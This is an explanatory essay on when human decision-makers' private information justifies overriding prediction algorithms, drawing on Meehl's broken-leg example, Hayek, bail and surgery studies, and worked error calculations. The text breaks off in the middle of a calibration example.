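# What users know that an algorithm's designers cannot see, and what follows for overriding it

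## What can a decision-maker know that an algorithm does not?

Shops use algorithms to forecast product sales, hospitals to estimate how long an operation will take, employers to rank applicants, and courts to predict whether a defendant will return for trial. Often a person reads the algorithm's output, considers what else they know about the case, and makes the final decision. Psychologists have long argued over whether using this extra knowledge helps, and their best-known example comes from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl.

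Meehl imagined a sociologist with a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) retells the case with numbers. From facts such as occupation and age, the formula gives a certain professor a 0.84 probability of going on Friday. Nobody would still believe that figure after learning, as the sociologist then does, that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast.

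The formula's builder had no reason to include broken legs, because they are so rare among cinema-goers. But there are many such rare facts, and together they may affect a sizeable share of cases.

### Meehl's warning

Meehl accepted the exception but distrusted how people used it. In the cinema case, it is almost certain that the man's leg is broken and that he will not go out to see a film in a hip cast. But a parole board that sets a formula aside because a prisoner seems to have changed may be wrong both about the change and about what it implies for his conduct after release.

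Research gave Meehl grounds for this distrust. Grove and Meehl collected 136 studies that compared human judgment with a formula or other mechanical rule in predicting health or behaviour. The rule was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equally accurate in another 64, and the human judges were more accurate in 8. The rule never had more information than the judges, and in most of the studies the judges had everything the rule used plus additional facts. In one early example, from 1943, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from aptitude tests, school records, interest and personality inventories, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation that used only one aptitude score and school grades did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

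From results like these Grove and Meehl draw an inference about exceptions. Take yes-or-no predictions. Where a clinician and a rule agree, they score the same, and where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If clinicians were right in most of their disagreements with the rule, they would come out ahead overall. They do not, so their departures from the rule tend to be mistakes. (For the studies that ended level, the arithmetic supports only a weaker claim, that the departures gained about as much as they lost.)

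This inference covers all disagreements taken together, and Grove and Meehl point out that most of them may have nothing to do with broken legs. Suppose a clinician disagrees with the formula in 20 of 100 cases. In 4 of these she has noticed a real broken leg, and she is right each time. In the other 16 she has only weighed the same facts differently, and she is right in 5. She is therefore right in 9 of the 20, while the formula is right in 11. Had she overridden the formula only for the 4 broken legs, she would have been right in 15. If she stopped making exceptions for broken legs but still overrode the formula in the other 16 cases, she would be right in only 5.

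So a poor overall record of overrides can include some very good ones. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tried to separate the good overrides from the rest. They provisionally advised clinicians to make exceptions for clear-cut broken legs, but to set a high threshold for doing so. Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl's test for a clinician who insists that a case is different was to count how often the clinician was right when he said so.

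### Who sees what, and when

The designer is whoever builds or configures the algorithm and decides how people will see and use its output, all before the individual case arises. The algorithm then receives certain recorded facts about the case and returns a prediction. Finally, the decision-maker sees the prediction, usually some of the recorded facts, and the case itself, such as the patient, the shop floor, or the defendant in court. An override is a final decision or prediction that differs from the algorithm's.

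The public features are the inputs that the algorithm uses. Private information is anything predictive that the decision-maker knows and the algorithm does not take into account. It need not be secret. A store manager and everyone else on the street know that the council will close the road next week, but the sales forecast does not use road closures. A surgeon has felt scar tissue that will slow the operation down, but the booking form has no field for it. A hiring manager has spoken to an applicant's former colleague. A judge hears in the courtroom that the defendant's sister has taken time off to drive him to his trial.

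Writers in different fields use different names for information that a decision-maker has and an algorithm lacks. Alur, Raghavan and Shah call it "side information" in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, and it lets an expert distinguish cases that the algorithm cannot. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), who ran an experiment with professional radiologists, call it "contextual information" in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*.

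Private information, as defined here, must have predictive value, which excludes much of what people believe they know. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania in which interviewers met each prisoner, had his file, and rated his prospects. Roughly a quarter of the parolees failed within a year, and none of the ratings predicted which ones; the largest correlation was 0.06. Three facts from the file (type of offence, number of convictions, and breaches of prison rules) predicted failure with a modest correlation of 0.22. The comparison covers only prisoners whom the board released, so it may understate how well the interviewers could predict. Still, the ratings give little sign that the interviewers' impressions had predictive value.

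Yet a person who gives a useless rating may still have had useful information. Dawes and colleagues also describe pathologists who scored biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine dimensions and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine scores predicted survival modestly. The pathologists had seen something informative on the slides but lost it when they combined what they saw into one rating.

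Some notation keeps these things apart.

- Y is the outcome: units sold, minutes in the operating theatre, or 1 if the professor goes to the cinema and 0 if he does not.
- X stands for the public features of the case.
- U stands for the decision-maker's private information about it.
- f(X) is the algorithm's prediction. It depends on X and on nothing else, so two cases with the same public features get the same prediction.
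- E[Y | X, U] is the average outcome among cases that share both the public features and the private information. It is the best prediction that anyone could make from everything known.

The impact of private information, v, is the gap in one case between the best prediction and the algorithm's:

v = E[Y | X, U] − f(X)

For the professor, f(X) is 0.84 and the best prediction is about 0, so v is about −0.84. If he has no cast and the sociologist knows only that he owns a bicycle, v is close to 0 and the algorithm's prediction needs no correction. Because v is specific to each case, a manager using the same algorithm may face a large v in one case and none in the next.

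Under the definition, f(X) can be a good prediction. Recht shows that the best prediction from X alone is the outcome rate among people with the same features, written E[Y | X]. If 84 out of every 100 people with the professor's features go to the cinema, a forecaster who must give all of them the same probability p, and whose penalty is the squared distance between p and the outcome, has an average penalty of 0.84(1 − p)² + 0.16p². This is lowest at p = 0.84, the group's outcome rate. A well-built algorithm comes close to this rate, which no prediction from the same features can beat on average.

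### Overrides with other causes

If the forecast for a store is 30 units and the manager orders 45, she may know about a street festival that the algorithm does not take into account. But there are other explanations, and you can't tell from the order alone which one is right.

She may have read the public features better than the algorithm did. Perhaps the forecast uses both the weather and the day of the week but misses that a warm Saturday sells far more than warmth and Saturday do separately. The gap v mixes this with private information, and it splits into two parts:

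v = (E[Y | X, U] − E[Y | X]) + (E[Y | X] − f(X))

The first bracket is what U adds to the public features. The second is the algorithm's error in using those features, which is zero when f(X) equals E[Y | X]. A designer with enough past cases can find and correct this error without asking the manager.

In the evidence that Dawes and colleagues review, statistical rules were uniformly better than people at combining the same data. Some studies suggest why. They divided each person's judgments into a component that a simple weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce, a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition about patterns, and random scatter. Only the weighted-sum component tracked the outcome. But these studies looked at judgments from inputs that researchers could code for a formula, so they are evidence against the manager's feel for warm Saturdays but not against her knowledge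 of the festival.

The manager may also want something different from what the designer had in mind. She may agree that 30 is the best forecast and order 45 anyway, because an empty shelf annoys her regular customers and unsold stock costs her little. Similarly, a judge and a risk tool can both put a defendant's chance of missing his hearing at 20 per cent, but the tool recommends detention above 15 per cent and the judge would accept a 25 per cent risk. Recht remarks that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that an evaluation by averages does not capture. The designer may be as unaware of the judge's goals as of her private information, but the goals do not help predict Y. A single fact can affect both the judge's goals and the prediction. If the defendant would lose his job in detention, that is a reason to spare him, and having the job may also make him more likely to turn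 up.

Finally, there is random error. A person shown the same case on two different days will often give two different answers, because of tiredness, the previous case, or no identifiable reason. Some orders of 45 are just random variation around 30. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, a study of how to ask forecasters for their views, deliberately separates this error from what forecasters know. It proposes asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use, which is close to asking for v directly.

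The sensible response depends on the cause. If the manager knew about the festival, the firm should want her to override. If she spotted the warm Saturdays, the firm should fix the forecast. If the cause is a difference in goals, they should discuss what the order is supposed to achieve. Scatter is a reason to leave the forecast alone.

Private information does not always justify a different decision. Dawes tested a cut-off on grades and test scores for admission to a graduate programme at Oregon. He told his colleagues on the committee that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but secretly passed them any applicant below it who had a particular strength that the scores missed. None of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength. Although the test measured the committee's opinion rather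 than how the students would have done, it illustrates that a real v may still be too small to change who gets the place.

### Complementarity

Complementarity means that a person and an algorithm together do better than either alone. Private information is one of its main possible sources, because when f(X) already equals E[Y | X], a person can improve on the algorithm's accuracy only by using information outside X.

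The size of the possible gain has a simple form. Measure error by the squared distance between prediction and outcome. Moving from f(X) to the best prediction from everything known then lowers the average error by exactly

E[v²]

that is, by the average of the squared impact over all cases. This holds because what remains of the error after the correction is, by construction, unpredictable from anything known, so it cannot offset or reinforce v on average. If the sociologist comes across a hip cast on one Friday in a thousand, the gain is 0.84² / 1000, or about 0.0007, next to an average error of about 0.13 for the formula alone. One kind of rare exception barely moves an average, however decisive it is for the man in the cast. A hundred different kinds, each as rare and as strong, would touch about one case in ten and bring roughly a hundred times the gain.

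E[v²] is an upper limit on the gain, because it assumes a decision-maker who recognises each v and corrects by the right amount. How much of that gain real people achieve depends on how they weigh their own estimate against the algorithm's. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* studies this weighing, and starts from the observation that people may sometimes hold useful private information even where the algorithm predicts better on average. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines their own estimate with the algorithm's imperfectly. One factor in the model is the information that the algorithm adds to what the person already has. A perfect reasoner who knew both U and all of X would gain nothing from the algorithm. The counsellors of 1943 had all of that information, and they still did no better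 than an equation with two variables. The case for pairing people with algorithms rests on the person knowing more and the algorithm combining information better.

Some evidence suggests that the extra knowledge can help. Dawes and colleagues list exceptions to the usual success of statistical rules, including two medical studies in which doctors who had seen the patients predicted or diagnosed better than a formula. They also cite a 1990 business study that found managers had inside information the models lacked. It recommended giving equal weight to the model's and the manager's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists contextual information improved their performance on average.

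Dawes and colleagues instead concluded from the medical cases that whatever the doctors noticed at the bedside could be added to the formula as a variable. They urged people to use their judgment to improve their models rather than combine the two case by case. Where that works, the doctor's observation moves from U to X, and the doctor no longer needs to correct the algorithm for it. Adding a variable requires someone to name it, record it for every patient, and gather enough cases to estimate its weight.

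## Why is this information out of the designer's reach?

A hospital cannot turn all of its doctors' bedside observations into variables. An observation may come too late or go unrecorded, or the doctor who relies on it may be unable to describe it. Sometimes the hospital has a record that the designer is not allowed to use. Some facts are too rare to learn from, and some people benefit from keeping what they know to themselves. These six causes need different remedies, and collecting more data helps with only some.

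### Six causes

The simplest cause is timing. A designer fits an algorithm to past cases, and the algorithm receives the facts of a new case at a fixed moment, such as midnight before a shop opens. Its prediction cannot reflect anything that happens later. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) thought that much of business consists of reacting to new information. He argued that goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day in response to things they did not know the day before, as when one supplier fails to deliver and another steps in.

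Fresher data can help when information is out of date, but only with the kinds of facts the algorithm already takes as inputs. A shop can recompute its forecast every hour, and a designer can re-estimate the algorithm as the population changes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city whose risk tool had been updated several times in this way. Change can also take inputs away. In early 2020, the city stopped using the version in the study when the pandemic ended in-person interviews with defendants.

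Other facts are available in time, but nobody records them. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm built to predict which New York City defendants would fail to return to court, based on their age, current charge and criminal record. A judge also sees how the defendant behaves and what he is wearing, usually the clothes he was arrested in. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on criminal risk tools, adds expressions of remorse and gang tattoos. A court could put a camera in the courtroom or add a field for remorse to its records, but clerks would have to fill in the field even in the thousands of cases where it made no difference.

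Before paying for this, a court would want to know whether the unrecorded facts predict anything. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this indirectly. They trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges by predicting, from the recorded facts alone, whether a judge would release each defendant. They then simulated releasing defendants in the order of these predictions. If the judges' extra observations had helped them, they should have done better than the imitation. The imitation did better by a wide margin, and Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the unrecorded influences "create noise, not signal".

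That result covers all these influences together, from a judge's mood to real evidence, so some of them may still be useful facts. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, a minority of judges outperformed an imitation of themselves. In a survey about when they set money bail, these judges put far more weight than the weaker judges on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. A court looking for new data fields could start with the factors the stronger judges emphasized.

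Adding a field does not help if people cannot say what belongs in it. Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a familiar face among a thousand, for example, but usually cannot explain how. Polanyi thought most of what people learn by practising a craft cannot be put into words, and that the part that can would be useless without the rest. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient looks wrong without being able to say why, and if she has to give a reason on a form, she will leave it blank or guess.

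The remedy is to record what the person perceives, together with the outcome, and let an algorithm learn from the examples. Nobody has to explain how to recognise a face for this to work, and Kleinberg and colleagues count face recognition among the tasks at which machine learning is surprisingly effective. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, gave an algorithm only the pixels of defendants' mug shots, and it accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions about whom to jail. So the photographs contained much of what influenced the judges, whether or not the judges could have described it. However, the algorithm predicted the judges' decisions, not how defendants would behave after release, and a judge may be wrong to respond to a face at all. The approach also needs a sensor that records what the person perceives,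 and a photograph of the operating theatre does not record how scar tissue feels to the surgeon.

In some cases good records exist, but law, privacy or logistics keeps designers from using them. The chest X-ray algorithm in the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues was trained on about 250,000 labelled images. Radiologists normally also have the treating doctor's reasons for requesting the X-ray, the patient's vital signs and the laboratory results. Hospitals store all of this, but data-privacy law and practical difficulties make it hard to obtain for training. To use it, designers would need legal permission and a way to link the record systems.

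Other omissions are deliberate. The bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues receive a report that shows the defendant's race, gender and place of residence beside a risk score that uses none of them. In about 10 per cent of cases, a pretrial officer also notes aggravating factors that the score does not consider. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that criminal risk tools leave out gender, and that treating women like men may overstate women's risk of reoffending. Where leaving gender out has this effect, it is private information in the sense used here, although everyone in the courtroom knows it. The designer knows which fact is missing and could add it if the rules allowed, though there may be good reasons to keep the rules.

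Some circumstances, like the broken leg, are too rare for a designer to learn their effect from data. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) opens with a remark by the surgeon Atul Gawande that no formula can allow for the infinite range of such exceptional events. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm on 443,751 New York cases, so a circumstance that arises once in 100,000 cases would appear about four times. Judges released about 74 per cent of defendants, and only a released defendant can fail to appear, so the designer would know the outcome in about three of those cases. Even if all three defendants came back to court, the designer could not tell whether the circumstance guarantees attendance or has no effect. About 15 per cent of released defendants fail to appear, so three ordinary defendants would all come back about 61 per cent of the time.

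More cases would help only slowly, because the designer would need about 40 million of them, roughly four years of every arrest in the United States, to see 300 outcomes for this one circumstance. Each such circumstance is rare, but together they add up across cases. People can deal with a rare circumstance the first time they meet it because they draw on knowledge from elsewhere. Meehl's sociologist, for example, did not need a sample of cinema-goers in hip casts. To do the same, an algorithm needs a source of general knowledge outside its own dataset.

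Finally, the person who knows something may gain by withholding or distorting it. Hayek describes a shipper who fills the empty holds of cargo steamers and a trader who exploits price differences between places. Both earn their living from knowing what others do not, and Hayek thinks they perform a useful service. He relies on everyday observation of commerce, but the same incentive is easy to recognise inside a firm. A store manager whose bonus depends on beating the sales forecast has a reason not to mention a street festival that would raise the forecast.

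Asking people for their information doesn't remove this incentive. Iakovlev and Liang describe a job applicant who tells an interviewer only the favourable facts about himself, and they cite experiments in which people who received such selective information only partly allowed for what was left out. An algorithm with an extra field for whatever the manager chooses to add would have a similar problem. The firm has to give the manager a reason to be honest or leave the decision to her, which creates other problems if her goals differ from the firm's.

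### Hayek's planner and the algorithm's designer

In his essay against central economic planning, Hayek argued that economists had misdescribed the problem of how best to use resources. Finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if one mind had all the information about resources and preferences, but no one ever does. The information is scattered among different people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces.

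Hayek grants that a panel of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, but they lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine that stands idle or surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. Almost everyone has some knowledge like this that nobody else has. To send it to a central authority, people have to turn it into statistics, which lump together items that differ in location, quality and other ways. The right decision may depend on those differences, so Hayek concludes that the planner has to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

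The man on the spot, by contrast, knows little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's answer to this problem is the price system. If a source of tin dries up, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and people everywhere use less, though hardly any of them need to know what happened.

Much of Hayek's argument also applies to algorithms. Like the statistics he described, a formula f(X) treats two shops with the same public features as the same, even if one has a festival outside. A designer who works before the case arises has about as little chance as Hayek's planner of knowing about the festival. Hayek's conclusion, that people who know the local circumstances should decide, also resembles the usual arrangement, in which a manager or judge has the final say.

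The parallel is weaker in other respects. Hayek said that knowledge of time and place cannot, by its nature, enter into statistics, but he meant the aggregates that a planning office would use. An algorithm can use single cases, including each item's location and quality, if someone has recorded them. Databases now hold much of what a planner in 1945 would have had to average away. The designer also has a smaller task than the planner, who has to fit millions of decisions together. A sales forecast has to be right about one shop, and a fact missing there need not spoil the forecast for any other.

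Algorithms also lack part of what makes decentralisation work in Hayek's account, which is that prices respond to local knowledge. When buyers act on what they know about tin, the price moves, and everyone else learns from it. A prediction, like a price, condenses much distant experience into one number, but when a manager raises her order because of the festival, the forecast for the shop down the road stays the same. The designer may later re-estimate the algorithm with her sales, but the sales figure does not include the reason for it.

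Hayek's shipper and a judge using a risk tool also face different incentives. The shipper loses his own money if he is wrong about which ships are half empty. A judge who wrongly overrides the tool usually loses nothing and, if he has detained the defendant, never finds out that he was wrong. Hayek counted providing suitable incentives as part of the problem to be solved. His argument is therefore good evidence that users know things the designer doesn't, but much weaker evidence that they will use this knowledge well.

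### Would more data close the gap?

One objection is that the shortage of data is temporary, because a designer can collect more cases or more facts about each case. More cases help with rare exceptions, at the slow rate worked out above, and reduce the algorithm's errors in using the public features it already has. More facts about each case move information from U to X.

People can choose what to look at. A doctor will ask a follow-up question based on one patient's answer that she would not ask the next patient, while an algorithm works through the same list of questions for everyone. Iakovlev and Liang ask whether being able to choose the questions is worth more than having a longer list.

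In Iakovlev and Liang's model, a person has n yes-or-no characteristics, and the outcome, such as the severity of an illness, depends on all of them. Some characteristics are standard, such as symptoms and laboratory tests, and every evaluator sees them. The rest are nonstandard, such as sleep patterns, religious practice or finances. The algorithm sees a fixed set of these, the same for every person. The human evaluator sees fewer, but they can differ from person to person. Both evaluators correctly work out the average outcome given what they have seen. They assume the human has the best possible conversation with the person, one that brings out whichever facts serve the person most, rather than modeling the conversation itself. The value of context is the gain from such a conversation over an evaluation based on the standard characteristics alone.

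This gain can be large. Suppose the outcome is +c when a certain standard characteristic matches a certain nonstandard one, and −c when it does not. Someone who sees only the standard characteristic can do no better than guess 0. Learning the nonstandard one as well changes the estimate to c or −c. Learning that a patient is fasting can similarly change how a doctor interprets dizziness.

Usually, though, the person does not know the function, and the main result depends on two assumptions about what they believe:

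- **Exchangeability.** Their beliefs would stay the same if someone shuffled the labels of the nonstandard characteristics or swapped yes and no. They have no idea which ones matter, or in which direction.
- **Constant unpredictability.** A longer list of characteristics makes the possible relationships more intricate, but the outcome as a whole becomes no easier to predict. Iakovlev and Liang chose this because algorithms with millions of inputs still predict imperfectly.

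Under these assumptions, the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of characteristics grows, even for whichever person in the population has the most to gain.

A small example with 20 nonstandard characteristics and no standard ones shows why. In the simplest case that fits the assumptions, each of the 2²⁰ possible combinations has its own independently drawn outcome. A conversation can reveal up to two characteristics, so there are 211 ways to choose what to reveal (nothing, one of 20 single facts, or one of 190 pairs). After any pair is revealed, the evaluator still averages over 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible combinations. Averages of that many draws are almost identical, with a standard deviation 1/512 of that of a single outcome. The best of 211 such averages is perhaps three of these small deviations above the mean, so even the ideal conversation shifts the evaluation by well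 under 1 per cent of the spread in outcomes. With more characteristics there are far more conversations to choose from, but the averages become so much more alike that the best one is even closer to the mean. By contrast, an algorithm that sees 18 of the 20 characteristics averages over only four combinations, and its evaluations account for a quarter of the variation in outcomes.

Iakovlev and Liang then find that a person who wants an accurate evaluation should prefer the algorithm to the human once there are enough characteristics. If the algorithm sees 90 per cent of them and the human 10 per cent, 14 characteristics are enough, given a fairly weak condition on the person's payoffs. Someone who dislikes risk and receives a wage equal to the evaluation should instead prefer the human, whose evaluations vary less because she knows less. Most designers of prediction algorithms want accuracy,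 so for them the result favours the algorithm's longer list of characteristics.

How widely this result applies depends mainly on exchangeability. In the example, two people who share 19 of their 20 characteristics have unrelated outcomes, and no fact is informative until nearly all the others are known. Private information is often different. Everyone knows that a hip cast will probably keep a man home on Friday night, so the theorem doesn't cover Gawande's broken leg, even though his remark introduces it. Iakovlev and Liang discuss a similar exception. A patient who lived near Chernobyl at the time of the 1986 disaster knows that this makes thyroid disease more likely, and telling the doctor is quite valuable however long the list of other characteristics. The result can also fail when only a few facts matter and all of them can come up in conversation, as when ten facts determine whether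 an applicant can do a job. In the Chernobyl case, a narrower claim still holds, which is that once the patient has mentioned the facts with known effects, they can expect to gain little from adding others.

The model also assumes that both evaluators have access to the same pool of characteristics. Iakovlev and Liang set aside information that the algorithm cannot obtain, for instance because of privacy rules. Late news and facts that a manager keeps to herself are unavailable to the algorithm too, however many characteristics its designer includes.

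So the long list should work better where the useful information is spread over many facts of unclear meaning, such as data from wearable devices. People keep an advantage when they know clear facts that the list lacks. The boundary between these cases can move. Iakovlev and Liang mention medical scans from which an algorithm diagnoses accurately using features that nobody can interpret. No short conversation could convey these features, but if researchers later manage to define them, a handful of them may be enough.

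### What systems that read text and images change

Systems that read text, images and company records can use a much wider range of facts than systems limited to a form with fixed fields. For example, they can use a notice about a road closure even if the form has no field for one. If a company connects such a system to its email and delivery logs, the system can also use that morning's news. This removes much of the timing problem, and much of the recording problem for facts that appear in writing or pictures. It also reduces the tacit problem where a camera captures what the expert sees. It may help most with rare exceptions. A language model can learn about hip casts from ordinary text and infer that a man in one will probably stay at home, even if no cinema's data include such a case.

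The other two causes remain even if software gets better at reading. A designer still needs permission to use patient records, and the store manager still has no reason to put the festival in writing. If she learns that software reads her email, she may become more careful about what she writes.

Many working tools do not yet use even the information that these systems could take in. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose 2026 review mainly covers studies from 2010 to 2025, report that most criminal risk tools still use older statistical methods and a few recorded facts, such as age, criminal history and pending charges. The Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American tool, uses nine factors. The review found only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board, though the search was not exhaustive. Machine learning tends to help most with text, audio and video, which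 these risk tools do not use. In radiology, Agarwal and colleagues still described clinical history as hard to obtain for training in the November 2025 revision of their paper. Their X-ray algorithm dates from 2019, so this is better evidence about access to records than about what a newer system could do with them.

A system may also receive a fact and make little use of it. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people and language models rated the creativity of products. Some descriptions covered only the product's features and use, while others had an extra sentence that put the product in context. The extra sentence shifted the human ratings but had little effect on the models' ratings. The experiment cannot show that the people judged better, because creativity has no outcome to check the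 ratings against. Models may also respond differently to context when they forecast sales or diagnose patients. Still, if the manager types a message about the festival and the forecasting system predicts 30 units regardless, she has information that the forecast doesn't reflect.

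## Why can the designer not say when to override?

If the manager's knowledge of the festival does not get into the forecast, the firm could try to tell her when to set the forecast aside, for example by showing the message "Use your own judgment today" beside some forecasts. But the designer has to program this message in advance, and the rule for showing it has the same inputs as the forecast. The message will therefore appear on the day of the festival and every other day that looks the same in the data, or on none of them.

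### Why the corrections cancel out

In an invented example from surgery, an algorithm predicts 120 minutes for a certain type of operation. The true mean is 115 minutes in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth, the surgeon knows that the patient has scar tissue, and the true mean is 165 minutes. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume no random variation, so each operation takes exactly its true mean.

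The booking form does not record scar tissue, so all ten patients get the same prediction. The best single prediction is 120 minutes, because 0.9 × 115 + 0.1 × 165 = 120. The impact of private information, v, is −5 minutes in an ordinary case and +45 minutes in a case with scar tissue. Over the ten cases, v averages zero.

This happens whenever f(X) is the best prediction from X, that is, whenever f(X) = E[Y | X]. Among cases with the same public features, the average of v is

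E[v | X] = E[ E[Y | X, U] | X ] − f(X) = E[Y | X] − f(X) = 0

The first step is just the definition of v. The second uses a standard rule about averages. Averaging the best predictions for each value of U over everyone with the same X gives the average outcome for that group. So if private information raises the estimate for some patients in the group, it must lower it for others, and the changes average to zero.

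The designer might notice that nine out of ten of these operations finish five minutes early, and tell surgeons to subtract five minutes from each prediction. The surgeons would then be exactly right nine times out of ten but off by 50 minutes the tenth time. The mean squared error would rise from 225 (0.9 × 5² + 0.1 × 45²) to 250 (0.1 × 50²).

Any other instruction based on X fails for the same reason. Suppose the designer tells users to move the prediction by some amount g(X), which can differ from one group of cases to the next. The mean squared distance from the best prediction becomes

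E[(v − g(X))²] = E[v²] + E[g(X)²]

The cross term is zero because, within each group, g(X) is constant and v averages zero. The instruction therefore increases the error by its own mean square, which is 5² = 25 in the example. Past outcomes may show the designer which way most cases go, but she cannot use them to find a correction that helps on average. If she did find one, f(X) would not be the best prediction from X, and she should build the correction into the algorithm.

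### Chance and private information look the same in the records

Perhaps the designer can at least say where users are likely to know something useful, even if she can't say what to do about it. The natural place to look is where the algorithm makes large errors. For cases with the same public features, the mean squared error has two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))² | X] = Var(v | X) + E[ Var(Y | X, U) | X ]

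The first part is what perfect use of private information would remove. The second is chance, which nobody could have foreseen. With enough past cases, the designer can measure their total, the left-hand side, very precisely, but cannot tell from data on X and Y how much of it comes from each part.

Suppose that in a second hospital this type of operation also takes 115 minutes nine times out of ten and 165 minutes the tenth time, but the long operations there result from bleeding that nobody can foresee. The two hospitals have identical records, so they should use the same algorithm, and its mean squared error is 225 in both. A perfect surgeon could remove all of this error in the first hospital but none of it in the second. The designer could not tell the two hospitals apart even with a million more records of X and Y from each.

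To distinguish them she needs data that depend on U, such as estimates that surgeons wrote down before operating. If these were higher before the long operations, the surgeons knew something. (Researchers have used real records to run tests of this kind, which come later.)

### The user's own error

Knowing that surgeons have private information is still not enough, because they may use it badly. Suppose a surgeon's estimates are right on average but miss the true mean by 10 minutes, measured as a standard deviation. A colleague knows just as much about scar tissue, but her estimates miss by 20 minutes. These are the mean squared errors they would get from four different policies:

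| Policy | Surgeon who misses by 10 | Surgeon who misses by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the algorithm | 225 | 225 |
| Always override | 100 | 400 |
| Override only for scar tissue | 32.5 | 62.5 |
| Override one case in ten at random | 212.5 | 242.5 |

If each surgeon must treat every case alike, the first should always override and the second never should. The designer cannot choose between these rules from data on operations alone, because the right rule depends on who is operating.

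Both surgeons do much better by overriding only for scar tissue. For the first, this gives 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 100 = 32.5. But only the surgeon can apply this policy, because only she knows which patients have scar tissue. The last row shows the result if the designer knows that one case in ten needs an override but not which one. Overriding the same number of cases at random helps the first surgeon only slightly, and the second does worse than if she had always followed the algorithm.

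In general, following the algorithm in a given case produces a loss of v², and overriding it produces a loss equal to the square of the user's typical error. Overriding is therefore better when the absolute value of v is larger than that error. A user whose typical error is between 5 and 45 minutes does better by overriding for scar tissue and following the forecast otherwise.

*On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) argues that people who cannot tell when the algorithm is wrong should not expect to improve on it, and that an intervention can raise accuracy merely by making people follow the algorithm more. If the second surgeon used to override every time and a training course persuades her never to do it, her error falls from 400 to 225. But she is no better at recognising the cases that need an override, and by never overriding she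 gives up the chance of reducing her error to 62.5.

How people react to advice also affects what the designer should recommend. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, model a designer who chooses a rule that uses X to recommend an action, recommend against it, or make no recommendation. A person with private information then decides. The expected result of any such rule is what would happen if everyone obeyed it, plus the gain or loss from people's departures from it. Data on cases and outcomes help the designer estimate the first part. To estimate the second, she has to know how people respond to recommendations, but she may have records only of decisions they made without the algorithm.

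McLaughlin and Spiess also ran an online experiment in which each participant made 25 made-up hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. Participants did best with an algorithm built on the assumption that people would comply only where they were uncertain. They did better than both unaided participants and any of the algorithms alone. So a designer who makes good assumptions about her users can give them more helpful recommendations without observing U. Even then, two applicants with the same recorded features get the same recommendation, whatever the manager has heard about one of them.

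### What a confidence score measures

Many algorithms report a confidence score, but the score is another function of X, so a rule to override when confidence is low uses no information beyond X. The surgery algorithm might report a typical error of 15 minutes, the square root of 225, for this type of operation. That figure would be the same for all ten patients, though it is far too low for the one with scar tissue, whose operation will run 45 minutes over, and too high for the other nine. The score also doesn't distinguish the hospital with scar tissue from the one with unforeseeable bleeding.

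Users could compare the score with their own confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) show in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that this can fail even when the score meets the usual standard of calibration, which means, for example, that the outcome should occur in 70 per cent of all cases with a score of 70 per cent.

They consider yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. The doctor forms her own confidence that the patient will benefit, then sees the algorithm's. They argue that a rational doctor who would treat at one pair of values would also treat if either or both were higher. They prove that in infinitely many situations every decision rule with this property performs worse than the best rule, even though the algorithm is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's confidence is informative. This can happen even when the algorithm's confidence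 is exactly the probability of benefit given X.

In an invented example, 100 patients have a score of 40 per cent and another 100 have a score of 60 per cent. The treatment is worthwhile if the chance of benefit is at least 30 per cent. In each group, the doctor feels confident about half the patients and doubtful about the rest.

- In the 40 per cent group, her feeling means nothing. Of the patients she is confident about, 40 per cent benefit, and so do 40 per cent of those she doubts.
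- In the 60 per cent group, her feeling means a great deal. All the patients she is confident about benefit, but only 20 per cent of those she doubts.

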